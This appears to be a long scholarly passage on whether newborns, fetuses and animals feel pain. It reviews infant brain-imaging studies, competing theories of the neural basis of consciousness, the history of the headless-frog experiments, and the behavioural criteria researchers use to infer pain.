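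The babies' response was also more widespread than the adults'. A poke of 128 millinewtons activated 14% of the brain in babies but less than 1% in adults, and the strongest poke activated only 9% of the adult brain. Babies' brains may be more sensitive to noxious stimuli, but their thinner skin could also send the brain a stronger signal. Some of the extra activity was in the auditory cortex, which the pokes did not activate in adults. Goksan and colleagues attribute the wider spread to immature connections within the cortex and between the hemispheres, so the spread is not a sign that the babies were in more pain.

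The comparison has the same weakness as scans of vegetative patients, because Goksan and colleagues did not test the babies with an equally noticeable harmless stimulus. Their argument also assumes that pain requires activity in the cortex. If it does, the scans show that full-term babies meet one condition for pain, but not whether they meet any others that pain requires.

Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, including Tor Wager, looked in newborns for the kind of pain-specific pattern that Wager had proposed (*Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, 2020). They used two patterns of brain activity that predict how much pain adults report. The neurologic pain signature tracks the intensity of pain from noxious stimuli. SIIPS1 accounts for differences in reported pain that the strength of the stimulus doesn't explain, such as those caused by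 expectation or a sense of control.

Each signature gives every point in the brain a weight, positive where activity goes with more pain and negative where it goes with less. To compare a scan with a signature, the researchers multiplied the activity at each point by its weight, added up the results and divided by the overall magnitudes of the two maps. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposites.

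Duff and colleagues tested two groups of full-term babies, of 15 and 22, with pokes of 64 and 128 millinewtons. At 128 millinewtons, the response matched the neurologic pain signature in both groups. Across the two forces, average scores on the signature ranged from 0.008 to 0.018 in babies and from 0.012 to 0.024 in adults. The scores were small even in adults, probably because the pokes were mild and single scans are noisy. The stronger poke produced a higher average score in both groups of babies, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the groups and looked only at regions with positive weights.

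The babies' responses did not match SIIPS1. Activity rose in regions where it normally falls as adults feel more pain. Duff and colleagues suggest that this is because newborns lack the expectations, motives and understanding of context that shape adult pain, though they also mention immature blood flow and weak inhibition as possible causes.

The absence of SIIPS1 matters because this pattern varies with reported pain even when the stimulus stays the same. The neurologic pain signature follows the stimulus as well as the report, so a baby's brain could match it by registering how strong the poke was. The babies could still have felt pain without the influences that SIIPS1 captures.

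Duff and colleagues also compared the adults' scans with four control patterns, including one for unpleasant emotion and one for social rejection, and found no match. They did not apply these controls to the babies, so they could not show that the babies' match with the pain signature was specific to pain. They call for further tests. Still, the resemblance to the adult pattern is stronger evidence than a list of active regions, because the signature has predicted reported pain in more than 40 groups of adults.

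### How the pain networks develop before term

These scans included only full-term babies. Jones and colleagues studied a much wider range of ages, and measured connections between brain regions instead of responses to a noxious stimulus. They used scans of 372 babies between 26 and 42 weeks of postmenstrual age from the Developing Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain images. All the babies were at most two weeks old, which limited the effect of life outside the womb. The babies slept naturally in the scanner for 15 minutes after a feed. The 98 adults in the comparison group lay awake in a dark room with their eyes open.

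The researchers chose 12 regions that adults consistently use when processing pain, which gives 66 possible pairs. For each pair, they calculated how closely activity in the two regions rose and fell together after removing the influence of the other ten. They then compared each baby with the adult average:

relative strength = correlation in the baby ÷ average correlation in adults

If the adult average for a pair was 0.20 and a baby's was 0.15, the baby's relative strength would be 0.75. Jones and colleagues set the minimum for counting a connection as present at the average relative strength of the connection between the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex in babies under 32 weeks. They chose this connection because earlier research had shown that it already works at that age.

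They then sorted the regions into three overlapping networks. The sensory network included the thalamus, the somatosensory areas and the back of the insula. The affective network included the anterior cingulate cortex, the amygdala and the front of the insula, and the cognitive network consisted mainly of prefrontal areas. The last two columns of the table compare each connection's strength at 40 to 42 weeks with its strength in adults.

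| Network | Number of connections reaches adult level | Average strength reaches adult level | Stronger than in adults | Weaker than in adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 34–36 weeks | 34–36 weeks | 70% | 0% |
| Affective | 36–38 weeks | 36–38 weeks | 40% | 10% |
| Cognitive | Not by 42 weeks | 36–38 weeks | 20% | 40% |

The developing brain grows too many connections and later removes some of them, so having stronger connections than an adult is not a sign of maturity. Jones and colleagues suggest that the excess in the sensory network might make it hard for a baby to tell where a pain is.

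Some connections appeared particularly late. No baby under 32 weeks had a connection between the front of the insula and either the amygdala or the anterior cingulate cortex. The connection between the primary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which may help combine the sensory and affective sides of pain, appeared at 32 to 34 weeks and reached adult strength at 36 to 38 weeks. Two of the prefrontal areas were not connected to each other in any baby under 36 weeks.

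The general trend is well supported, since age accounted for half the variation in how many connections a baby had. The evidence about the youngest babies is much weaker, because only eight were under 32 weeks and another eight were between 32 and 34 weeks, compared with 182 at 40 to 42 weeks. The study also used the youngest eight to set the minimum strength for counting a connection as present. An "absent" connection is therefore one weaker than this minimum, and its fibres might already have been in place.

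### From resting connections to awareness

Jones and colleagues infer that preterm babies can register the sensory features of a noxious stimulus but are less able to process how aversive it is, and "are not capable of conscious appraisal". Earlier in the paper, they suggest more cautiously that newborns may not be consciously aware of the stimulus, because the prefrontal cortex is still largely unconnected. Lacking conscious appraisal is different from lacking awareness, since a baby might feel a pain without being able to judge what it is and how much it matters.

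The scans support the claim about appraisal better than the claim about awareness. Jones and colleagues cite the sleep recordings in *Filtering the reality* to support the idea that conscious perception requires the prefrontal cortex, but those recordings did not test whether anyone can feel pain without it. Global workspace theory would support the inference, but recurrent processing theory and Merker's theory would not.

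Roger's case is a reason to doubt that immature affective connections make pain less unpleasant. Roger found icy water unbearable even though he had lost nearly all the tissue that these connections join. But his brain had developed normally for 28 years before the infection, so the rest of it may have been able to support unpleasantness in a way that a preterm baby's brain can't.

Connections at rest also don't reliably predict how the brain responds to injury. The affective network, which includes the amygdala and the front of the insula, reaches adult strength by 38 weeks, yet neither region responded to the pokes in Goksan's full-term babies. The pokes may have been too weak, or a connection that works during sleep may not be enough to make a region respond to a noxious stimulus.

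The babies were asleep and the adults awake, which could also have affected the comparison, since sleep changes how brain regions work together. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the scanning methods differed between the groups. They left out the brainstem because studies of adult pain do not consistently link it to the sensory, affective or cognitive processing that interested them. Their results therefore show when the cortical networks mature, but are not evidence against a theory that places pain lower in the brain.

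### Does pain have to be learned?

The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire, who has written about fetal pain for more than thirty years, once set the most demanding requirement. Dominsky and Solt report that in 1999 he suggested that pain requires about 12 months of development after birth. In the abstract of *Fetal pain* (2008), he accepted that features of the nervous system at 7, 18 and 26 weeks might suggest pain, but argued that they don't show whether the fetus is conscious and can't explain what its pain would be like.

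This argument takes adult pain as its model. Someone with a stubbed toe feels pain in a particular place, recognises it as their own and usually knows what caused it. Much of this comes from memory and experience, which a newborn has had little chance to acquire. On this view, connections between the thalamus and the cortex make pain possible, but the child still has to develop the capacity to feel it, just as a child with a working voice still has to learn to speak.

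One objection is that the argument treats an adult's understanding of pain as part of the pain itself. A dog may not know that it is the one in pain, or why, but few people would conclude that it feels none. A defender could reply that it is unclear what kind of experience is left without a sense of where the pain is, what caused it and whose it is. That leaves open what a newborn's pain is like, but being unable to describe an experience is not a reason to deny that it exists.

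Derbyshire no longer holds the earlier view. In *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, Derbyshire (2026) explains that it rested on the beliefs that consciousness requires the cortex and that pain requires awareness of oneself as being in pain. Over two decades, evidence accumulated that the cortex might not be necessary, including Roger's case and the study of people born unable to feel pain. Derbyshire now accepts that structures below the cortex might support a more immediate and less reflective pain, and thinks a fetus is developed enough to meet the requirements for it by around 18 weeks.

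The evidence doesn't fully explain this change. Neither Roger's case nor the study of pain-free people shows that anyone can feel pain without a cortex. The bigger change was in what Derbyshire counts as pain. Someone who still thought that pain required self-awareness could accept all the new findings and still deny that newborns feel it. Derbyshire claims only that nobody can rule out pain in newborns or fetuses.

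### Does pain require the thalamus and cortex to be connected?

In a 2005 review, Lee and colleagues argued that conscious pain becomes possible only once the pathways from thalamus to cortex begin to work. Dominsky and Solt report that Lee's group placed this at 29 or 30 weeks of gestation. On this view, feeling pain requires no learning, so a full-term newborn could feel it.

Frohlich and Bayne give another reason to think that these connections matter. Spinal anaesthesia, which blocks signals from the body, puts young infants' brains into a sleep-like state. The immature brain may therefore need incoming signals to stay conscious. If so, a fetus or very preterm baby whose thalamus can't yet pass signals to the cortex would be unlikely to be conscious.

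Critics of this position point to the subplate, which receives signals from the thalamus several weeks before the cortex does. Dominsky and Solt think that this weakens any simple rule that pain requires a mature cortex. But they add that nobody has shown that the subplate and thalamus are enough for conscious pain. Children with hydranencephaly who cry when hurt raise a similar doubt about whether pain requires the cortex, but it is also uncertain what they feel.

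The threshold of 29 or 30 weeks is also approximate. Jones and colleagues note that a skin-breaking procedure can produce a response in the cortex from 28 weeks. The connections mature gradually, so the date depends partly on how strong a response researchers require before they call the pathway functional.

### Is the brainstem enough?

Sal-Sarria and colleagues argue that feeling depends on two systems in and around the upper brainstem. The ascending reticular activating system, a network of cell groups with fibres that spread throughout the brain, keeps the brain awake. The periaqueductal grey makes that wakefulness pleasant or unpleasant. They point out that damage to the activating system can cause coma, and that extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey has eliminated nearly all signs of consciousness in several mammal species and in a few people.

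Both systems develop early. Fibres from the locus coeruleus begin to spread towards the cortex and thalamus at 8 to 12 weeks. By 19 weeks, the periaqueductal grey has receptors for opioids and several other chemical messengers. At 23 to 28 weeks, a fetus stops reacting to a repeated vibration but reacts again to a new stimulus. Regular alternation between active and quiet sleep appears by 28 weeks. Sal-Sarria and colleagues conclude that consciousness most likely begins in the third trimester but do not rule out an earlier start.

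Critics sometimes cite the lack of myelin in the fetal cortex as evidence that a fetus can't be conscious. Sal-Sarria and colleagues reply that the brainstem systems for feeling rely mainly on slow fibres with little or no myelin, so these systems could work before the cortex matures.

Evidence from brain damage shows that these systems are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. Damage to the arousal system might abolish consciousness because it leaves the cortex inactive. An animal with a damaged periaqueductal grey might be unable to express emotion, whether or not it still feels any.

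Some of the behaviour cited as evidence that newborns are conscious is weak evidence too. Withdrawal from aversive stimuli is cited as a hallmark of consciousness, but the spinal cord can produce it alone. Sleep cycles show that the arousal system works, but it also works in vegetative patients.

Their proposed date gives little reason to favour the brainstem over the cortex. The activity patterns they emphasise become organised at about the same time as the thalamus connects to the cortex, and they themselves link some of the early patterns to those connections. If a baby first felt something at 29 weeks, that would fit their theory and that of Lee and colleagues equally well. Evidence of feeling at 20 weeks would favour a theory in which feeling does not need the cortex, but nobody knows how to obtain it.

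The same theories give the possible ages for pain in the womb. A fetus and a preterm baby of the same postmenstrual age are at a similar stage of development, but their surroundings may affect how awake they are. In 2010 the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists said that chemicals in the womb keep the fetus continuously asleep. Dominsky and Solt cite observations that fetuses are awake for 9% to 21% of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy, and the College no longer relied on the argument in its 2022 review. The College still considered pain unlikely before 28 weeks, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says it is impossible until at least 24 or 25 weeks. As early as 18 to 20 weeks, a fetus's stress hormones can rise when a needle enters its body, which is good evidence of nociception but does not show that the fetus feels pain.

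### Testing for consciousness without using pain

Researchers can also ask whether babies are conscious of anything at all. If a newborn consciously hears sounds, and noxious signals reach the same brain, felt pain becomes much more likely. Frohlich and Bayne prefer this approach because nobody has a well-established way to distinguish pain from nociception in young infants. To avoid relying on one test or theory, they look for several signs that indicate consciousness in adults and ask whether they appear in infants at about the same age.

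In one test, a baby hears short groups of tones, most of which end with a tone that differs from the rest. Because most groups end this way, a group of identical tones breaks the larger pattern. In adults, the brain generally shows a late response to this break only when the person is conscious. Researchers have found a similar response in three-month-olds, newborns, and even fetuses from 35 weeks of gestation. But the fetuses did not respond to the odd tone within a group, so they may have heard each group as one sound and noticed only that a familiar sound had changed.

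Other signs appear later. When two images follow each other quickly, adults often miss the second because they are still attending to the first. This effect, called the attentional blink, lasts about 200 milliseconds in adults and 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds. Five-month-olds also consistently combine speech sounds with lip movements. Adults played the sound "ba" while watching someone say "ga" often hear "da", but only if they consciously see the lips.

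Research on brain networks points to an earlier date. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness in full-term and preterm infants* (2022) reports that newborns have key features of the networks that combine information across the brain by full term. In nearly 300 newborns, activity in the default mode network, which is active when the mind wanders, already varied in relation to activity in an attention network. Adults regain a similar relationship as they recover consciousness after anaesthesia. The newborns' networks still have to change substantially before they resemble an adult's, which is consistent with the weak prefrontal connections that Jones and colleagues found.

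Frohlich and Bayne conclude that consciousness is probably present by five months, and that newborns plausibly have at least brief periods of it. In reply, *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* accepts their method but notes that other signs point to a late start. The estimated date therefore depends on which signs researchers include and how they weigh them.

Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it. A one-month-old may hear a voice but fail to combine it with moving lips because its sight or attention is immature. Measures designed for adults can either underestimate or overestimate consciousness at other stages of development, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*.

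Most specialists think that consciousness starts early. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 44% thought that it first develops before birth but after about 24 weeks, and only 6% chose an age of six months or later. They agreed less about the main basis of infant consciousness in the brain. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 42% chose the sensory cortex, 28% structures below the cortex and 22% the frontal cortex, while 42% were undecided.

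A more direct test may become possible. In adults, researchers can stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is, which distinguishes conscious from unconscious states very accurately. Using the pulse on very young babies would be unethical, so Frohlich and Bayne are working on a version that uses sounds or other sensory stimuli. Early results are mixed. The brain's spontaneous activity becomes more complex around birth, but its response to sounds becomes simpler. The earliest age with a positive result on their list is 35 weeks, in fetuses, so these tests do not yet help with a baby at 27 weeks.

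## Whether flexible avoidance requires consciousness

Most tests for consciousness in infants rely on brain recordings, while people who study animals have more often argued from behaviour. A leg can pull away from a flame by reflex even after the spinal cord is severed, but an animal that endures the flame to reach food, or avoids that place the next day, seems to be doing more than a reflex can. Many biologists and philosophers take this flexible avoidance, which changes with learning, circumstances or competing needs, as a sign of felt pain. Physiologists argued about a similar idea in the 1850s, after an experiment in which headless frogs changed how they wiped acid off their legs.

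### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Fixed reflexes are enough to deal with immediate threats, such as a flame touching the skin.
2. Some creatures do more. They weigh damage against other needs, learn from it and adapt how they avoid it.
3. Only felt pain could enable a creature to do this.
4. Therefore, these creatures feel pain.

The withdrawal reflex supports the first step, and ordinary observation of animals supports the second. The dispute is about the third. Its strong form is that flexible avoidance is impossible without felt pain, so a single creature that avoids damage flexibly while feeling nothing would refute it. In a weaker form, flexible avoidance is good evidence of felt pain but not proof, so exceptions weaken the evidence without eliminating it.

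Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, illustrates the weaker idea with a library catalogue. A card in the catalogue is a useful guide to whether a book is on the shelf, even though staff sometimes leave the card there after lending the book. A book can also be on the shelf without a card. Likewise, neither form of the argument implies that a creature feels nothing if it doesn't avoid damage flexibly.

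### The headless frogs

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on frogs that he had beheaded. Others later repeated the most famous one, usually after destroying the frog's brain with a needle. The experimenter hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and the frog wipes the acid off with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and reapplies the acid. The frog typically wipes with its other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

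The British physiologist Marshall Hall had explained the first kind of wipe as a mechanical reflex. Pflüger thought the second wipe was different because the frog had found another way to reach the same end. He took this as a sign of consciousness and concluded that the spinal cord produces consciousness independently of the brain.

The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned such movements before it lost its brain and was now carrying them out mechanically. But brainless frogs also made movements they had almost certainly never practised. When an experimenter laid one on its back, held a leg straight up and put acid on it, the frog raised its other leg to the same odd position and wiped at the acid. This is evidence against rehearsed movements, but it doesn't rule out an inherited, general mechanism for bringing one leg to wherever the other is.

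Over the next few decades, physiologists worked out which parts of the brain each ability needs. A frog without cerebral hemispheres can still see, swallow, jump and swim, but only when prompted. In 1871 William Rutherford reported that frogs switch to the other foot even with the spinal cord cut below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain. Klein notes that researchers agreed on such facts quite easily once they specified what they had cut, but they could not agree on whether the frog was conscious.

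Pflüger's main defender in Britain was the writer and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who held that choosing a means to an end is the mark of sensation and will. Lewes was confident that he could find in a brainless frog any behaviour his critics accepted as a sign of feeling in an intact animal. They would then have to accept that the brainless frog felt something, or admit that they had no reason to think that intact animals, including other people, felt anything.

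The dilemma was weaker than it sounds, because a critic could still tell the two kinds of frog apart by counting spontaneous action, which has no outside stimulus, as a sign of will. Lewes had at first counted it too, alongside other signs. He dropped it after accepting that frogs without cerebral hemispheres don't act spontaneously, and argued that there is no sharp line between spontaneous actions and reflexes.

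The English biologist T. H. Huxley accepted that the frogs behaved purposefully but denied that this showed consciousness. In an 1874 lecture, he compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. He applied this view, now called epiphenomenalism, to healthy people as well as frogs. If he was right, felt pain never causes anyone to do anything, so the third step of the argument is false.

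Huxley also thought that only the brain produces consciousness, since people lose consciousness when part of the brain is badly injured. Lewes answered that destroying the medulla stops an animal breathing, even though breathing also needs lungs and blood. Losing an ability after an injury therefore doesn't prove that the injured part produces it alone. Huxley admitted that logic couldn't refute the idea that the spinal cord has experiences it can't report, but said that nobody could prove the idea either.

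In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote that such arguments could go on refuting each other forever. Klein agrees that the experiments couldn't settle the matter, because whether researchers saw a conscious frog or a machine depended on whether they already assumed that purposeful behaviour is a sign of consciousness. In Klein's account, physiologists came to agree with Huxley by the end of the century because research into mechanical explanations flourished. In a 1911 textbook, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon gave directions for Pflüger's experiment and told students, with hardly any argument, that purposeful movements need not be intended.

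Klein goes further and treats the rival views about whether consciousness controls behaviour as research conventions, which can be useful but not true or false. This is hard to extend to the frog's pain, because the acid either hurt the frog or didn't, even if no experiment could show which. The success of mechanical explanations is also some evidence on the question, because if physiologists can explain the second wipe without mentioning feeling, they have less reason to take it as a sign that the frog felt anything.

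### Freedom to choose

Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, defend a modern version of the third step. They argue that a biological system needs felt pain to work if it chooses freely among possible actions by predicting their results.

Farnsworth and Elwood contrast an animal that follows built-in rules of the form "in this state, do that" with one that has what they call anticipatory behavioural autonomy. However many rules the first animal has, they already determine what it does, so pain would add nothing. The rules can even allow some learning, such as reacting more strongly to a repeated stimulus. The second animal has an internal model of itself and its surroundings. It uses the model to predict the result of each possible action and picks the action with the best predicted result.

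To avoid harm flexibly, an animal has to compare very different outcomes, such as a meal and a burn, on a single scale of value, much as economists use utility to compare cinema tickets with cheese. Farnsworth and Elwood think that felt pain gives injury a place on this scale, which makes escaping harm or protecting a wound a high priority but still lets the animal put something more urgent first.

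They also suggest how such a system might work. The brain compares signals from the senses with a target state. A strong noxious signal creates a large gap between the two, and the animal's model of itself settles into a particular state. That state triggers the release of hormones that make escape and guarding easier to start and other behaviour harder. In their view, pain is what it feels like to be in that state.

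Their evidence includes Elwood's experiments on hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells. The researchers wired the shells to shock the crab's abdomen. Of 123 shocked crabs, 61 left their shells, and 29 of those groomed the shocked area. Four tried to climb the wall of the chamber. No unshocked crab did any of these things. In a later experiment, shocked crabs were less likely to leave if the water smelled of a predator. Goldfish spent more time in a feeding area where they were shocked when they were hungrier, and less when the shocks were stronger.

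Farnsworth and Elwood doubt that built-in rules could produce such trade-offs, because the rules would have to be very complex and the animals seem to make these trade-offs in unfamiliar situations. They suggest that mussels and oysters, which live fixed in place with few options, might not benefit from pain.

The differences between the crabs are weak evidence of free choice, because each crab could have followed the same rules from a different starting state. For Farnsworth and Elwood, a free choice depends on a computation inside the animal and isn't random. But a system that predicts results, scores them and picks the one with the highest score also follows a rule, even if it learned how to score them. The difference between an automaton and a free agent may then be one of complexity, and it is unclear at what point pain would become necessary.

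A scale of value also doesn't have to be felt. Farnsworth and Elwood connect the scale with pain by identifying the feeling with a particular state of the animal's self-model. This resembles Merker's proposal that a suitable simulation of the body in its surroundings is conscious. If either theory is right, flexible avoidance of the right kind shows felt pain. Someone who rejects Farnsworth and Elwood's theory can accept their whole account of how animals choose without accepting that the animals feel anything.

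### People who never feel pain

People born unable to feel pain seem to show what pain is for. The surgeon Paul Brand examined a four-year-old called Tanya at a leprosy hospital in Louisiana. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes how, as a toddler, she bit off the tip of a finger and happily painted with the blood. She walked on a dislocated ankle without limping, and looked bored while Brand probed an infected wound down to the bone. By the age of 11, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

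Her case was unusually severe, but serious injuries are common in people with this condition. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* reports on five people with one genetic form, three of whom had lost the tip of the tongue in childhood by biting it. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, cite a group of 35 patients with another form who had 358 procedures under anaesthetic, about ten each. In earlier decades, almost 20% of affected children died before the age of three, but *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* notes that survival has improved considerably.

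Not all the early deaths were caused by the inability to feel pain. Children with the form in that last estimate also can't sweat normally, and their body temperature can rise to fatal levels. But the injuries leave little doubt that these patients lack something people need.

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021), Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman think that the poor health of people with reduced pain sensitivity strengthens the case that the feeling of pain matters, not only information about damage. Allen disagrees, because several parts of these people's nociceptive system don't work. Without a comparison in which only the feeling is missing, nobody can attribute their injuries to its absence.

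The genetics supports Allen. Mckenzie and colleagues explain that in some forms of congenital insensitivity to pain, the nerve fibres that detect damage die or never develop properly. In another, the fibres lack a working version of a sodium channel that they need to send signals. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* describes the central problem as a failure to transmit signals about possible damage along the nociceptive pathway. The spinal cord and brain therefore lose information they would need to learn from an injury even if learning didn't require feeling, so these patients' failure to learn doesn't show that it does.

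Leprosy can damage nerves in the limbs, with similar results. While working with patients in India, Brand began to suspect that much of their disfigurement came from injuries they did not notice rather than directly from the infection. He was still investigating this idea when he visited New Guinea and saw an old man who had already lost all his fingers reach into hot coals to retrieve a yam.

Brand later tried to replace the missing warnings. His team fitted gloves and socks with pressure sensors that triggered sounds or lights when a patient used dangerous force. Patients often ignored these warnings if they wanted to finish a task. The team then made the sensors deliver an electric shock to the armpit, where patients could still feel pain. Some patients switched the device off before doing something that would trigger a shock.

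These results suggest that knowing about danger is not enough to make people avoid it. Patients consciously heard the sounds and saw the lights, but that didn't make them stop. They needed a signal with more control over their behaviour, and ordinary pain has that control partly because nobody can switch it off. But the experiment does not show that the signal has to be felt, because Brand's team never tested an unfelt signal that controlled behaviour as strongly as pain does. The shock also sent a full nociceptive signal through healthy nerves, so its effects can't be attributed to the feeling alone.

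A better test would need people who process noxious signals normally but don't find them unpleasant. People with asymbolia come closest, and Schilder and Stengel's patient had self-inflicted injuries. But asymbolia usually follows brain damage that may also affect learning and planning, so we can't tell from a single case whether the injuries resulted from those effects or from the loss of unpleasantness.

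### Avoiding damage without feeling

Some of the best evidence against the strong claim comes from Grau's rats, which learned to hold up a leg to avoid shocks after researchers cut their spinal cords. Allen adds that spinal cords cut off from the brain also show two effects that psychologists usually explain by attention. Repeating a cue before training weakens later learning about it, and a noticeable cue can block learning about a fainter one. A defender of the strong claim could say that the cord itself feels something, but would then have to attribute that feeling to people with spinal injuries who sincerely report feeling nothing below the injury.

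Another example is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 nerve cells. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, describes how these worms learn to avoid a smell that researchers have paired with harmful acid, and can remember the link for up to 24 hours. Whether they cross a strip of harmful copper to reach an attractive smell also depends on how strong each is, and they make this choice using only a handful of nerve cells. Irvine assumes that the worm isn't conscious and admits that this might beg the question. Someone could reject the example by arguing that the worm feels pain, but would then be attributing pain to an animal with far fewer nerve cells than an insect.

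People can also do complicated things without being aware of them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers once argued that all animal behaviour might be like driving while distracted, or like blindsight, in which people identify things they say they can't see. Allen finds both comparisons weak. Distracted drivers don't remember what they did, and there is no evidence that animals have the same trouble. People with blindsight have to be trained to respond and asked to guess, while animals respond to what they see unprompted. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex also differ from healthy monkeys in many of the ways that people with blindsight differ from people with normal sight. Driving and blindsight show that some skilled behaviour can happen without awareness, but not that all flexible avoidance can.

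Kolodny and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is trained with rewards for avoiding danger and apparently needs no feelings to do this well. They call such a system an "AI zombie". They still think that pain has a function in animals. On their theory, several plans compete to control the animal, and pain counts against each of them. Someone reaching into brambles for blackberries keeps going despite the thorns only if the plan's level of confidence is high enough to outweigh the pain. They say this doesn't necessarily work better than connecting a damage signal directly to whatever suppresses a bad plan. They suggest that pain might make behaviour more flexible, or that once it had evolved, it could not easily be replaced.

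Defenders of the argument can reply that these examples are all too simple or narrow. The spinal cord learns one movement, the worm follows smells, and the car does one job. None of them combines many kinds of information to deal with a new situation, which supposedly requires feeling.

Experiments on learning partly support this reply. Allen describes a study in which people heard a tone and then felt a puff of air on the eye. If the tone was still sounding when the puff came, everyone learned to blink at the tone, whether or not they had noticed the connection. If the tone stopped half a second or a second before the puff, only some people learned, and they were the same people who could later describe the order of events. Learning across a gap therefore seems to be associated with awareness in people. Rabbits can also learn across such a gap.

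This link supports the weak version of the argument but doesn't establish the strong one. Awareness may be necessary for this kind of learning, or whatever causes people to learn the order may also cause them to notice it. A puff of air isn't very painful either, so the result concerns awareness of events rather than suffering. The reply that machines are too narrow becomes less convincing as engineers build more general ones. If a machine avoided damage as flexibly as a mammal, defenders of the argument would have to say that it felt pain or accept that flexible avoidance isn't enough to show pain.

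### Which behaviour is good evidence?

Irvine examined 14 criteria that Lynne Sneddon and colleagues proposed in 2014 for recognising pain in animals. A behaviour is a valid sign of felt pain only if the experiment produces pain in a creature that can feel it, the pain causes the behaviour, and nociception alone could not produce the same result. Irvine used the worm to check this last condition, reasoning that any behaviour it shows does not require felt pain.

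Many of the criteria failed. The worm has chemical and hormonal stress responses to harmful heat, and morphine reduces its avoidance of heat. A weaker reaction after a painkiller therefore doesn't show that an animal was in pain. The table gives Irvine's verdicts on the behaviours that people cite most often as signs of flexible avoidance.

| Behaviour | Example | How it might happen without felt pain | Irvine's verdict |
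|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding or rubbing a wound | Shocked hermit crabs groom the place | Nociceptors become more sensitive around an injury | Unclear |
| Weighing damage against other needs | Hungry goldfish put up with more shocks | A few nerve cells combine the two signals | Depends on how complex the choice is |
| Learning to avoid a place | Goldfish avoid part of a tank for at least a day | No known example in the worm, which follows smells | Valid |
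| Seeking pain relief | Lame chickens choose feed containing a painkiller | The animal learns to prefer whatever weakens the nociceptive signal | Unclear |

Wound guarding is the weakest evidence of the four. After an injury, nociceptors respond to lighter touch, so an animal may avoid using an injured leg because each step triggers a withdrawal reflex. Irvine adds that an animal rubbing a wound may just be trying to remove an irritant. Guarding that involves planning, such as avoiding activities likely to reopen the wound, would be better evidence.

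Trade-offs range from weak to fairly strong evidence, depending on how many things the animal weighs. The worm balances a good smell against a bad chemical, much as a goldfish balances hunger against a shock. In some early experiments, hermit crabs seemed to weigh a shock against the quality of their shell, but the placement of the wires may have made the shock stronger in poor shells. Irvine finds the way crabs choose a new shell more convincing. They combine what they see with what they feel inside and outside the shell, and remember this information for up to 40 minutes.

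The strength of the evidence from pain relief depends on what researchers already assume. Injured chickens learned which colour of feed contained a painkiller and then ate more of it. This is good evidence that lameness hurts if we already accept that chickens feel pain, but it is weaker evidence that they feel pain at all, because the birds might simply have learned to prefer feed that reduced nociceptive activity. Zebrafish entered a bare tank they normally avoid when its water contained a painkiller. Such a trade-off is somewhat better evidence of felt pain, but only if the choice is complex enough.

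Irvine rates learned place avoidance highest because an animal that avoids a place seems to have a map of its surroundings with the danger marked on it. This reasoning draws on Merker's theory, so the rating is only as well supported as that theory. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a network spread across the cortex would want more evidence than a map, and a self-driving car also tracks where hazards are, though no one supposes that it feels them.

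Irvine accepts that the useful signs of pain are signs of consciousness in general, such as spatial memory and decisions that combine several kinds of information. Relying on these signs makes the tests better, but also makes them depend on an unsettled theory of consciousness. An animal that passes several different tests is more likely to feel pain than one that passes a single test, unless the same simple mechanism could explain all the passes.

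Researchers also use the same measures to judge both whether a subject feels pain and how much. A facial expression scale for laboratory rats can show when a rat is in more pain, if one already accepts that rats feel pain. It can't show that they do, because the expressions are largely reflexes. The same applies to scales for newborns and unresponsive adults.

### Infants and patients who cannot move freely

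The tests that give the best evidence in animals are nearly impossible for these patients. A newborn can't leave a room where a nurse pricked its heel, choose a bottle that contains a painkiller or give up food to avoid a needle. It can do little more than withdraw, grimace and cry. Irvine points out that even movements of the whole body can be reflexes. For example, stroking a newborn's back beside the spine makes the whole trunk curve towards that side. So a baby who squirms all over after a heel prick may not be showing anything more flexible than a leg withdrawal.

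Someone who can hardly control their limbs may fail to show flexible avoidance even if they feel pain, so the failure is only weak evidence that they don't. It is stronger evidence in animals that can move freely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor starts with a 50% chance that such an animal feels pain, and that 80% of the animals that feel pain pass the test, as do 10% of those that don't. A pass raises the chance to 89%, and a failure lowers it to 18%.

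Suppose the doctor gives a similar test to patients with severe motor disability, and only 4% of those who feel pain pass, compared with 0.5% of those who don't. A pass again raises the chance that a patient feels pain to 89%, because patients who feel pain are eight times as likely to pass. But a failure lowers it only to 49%, because nearly everyone fails. Real figures for these groups don't exist, but the same reasoning applies whenever paralysis or immaturity makes a test almost impossible to pass.

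Patients with covert awareness are conscious but would fail any test of flexible avoidance that relied on their arms or legs, so failing such a test doesn't show that a patient is unconscious. Motor disability may also be why only 9% of caregivers in the hydranencephaly survey had seen the child turn to or touch a part of the body that hurt.

Positive results are more informative but need careful interpretation. Localisation normally counts as a sign of minimal consciousness, yet Pflüger's frogs did something very similar without a brain. The case for treating it as better evidence in people than in frogs therefore depends on the cortex's role in human reaching, as well as on how purposeful the movement looks.

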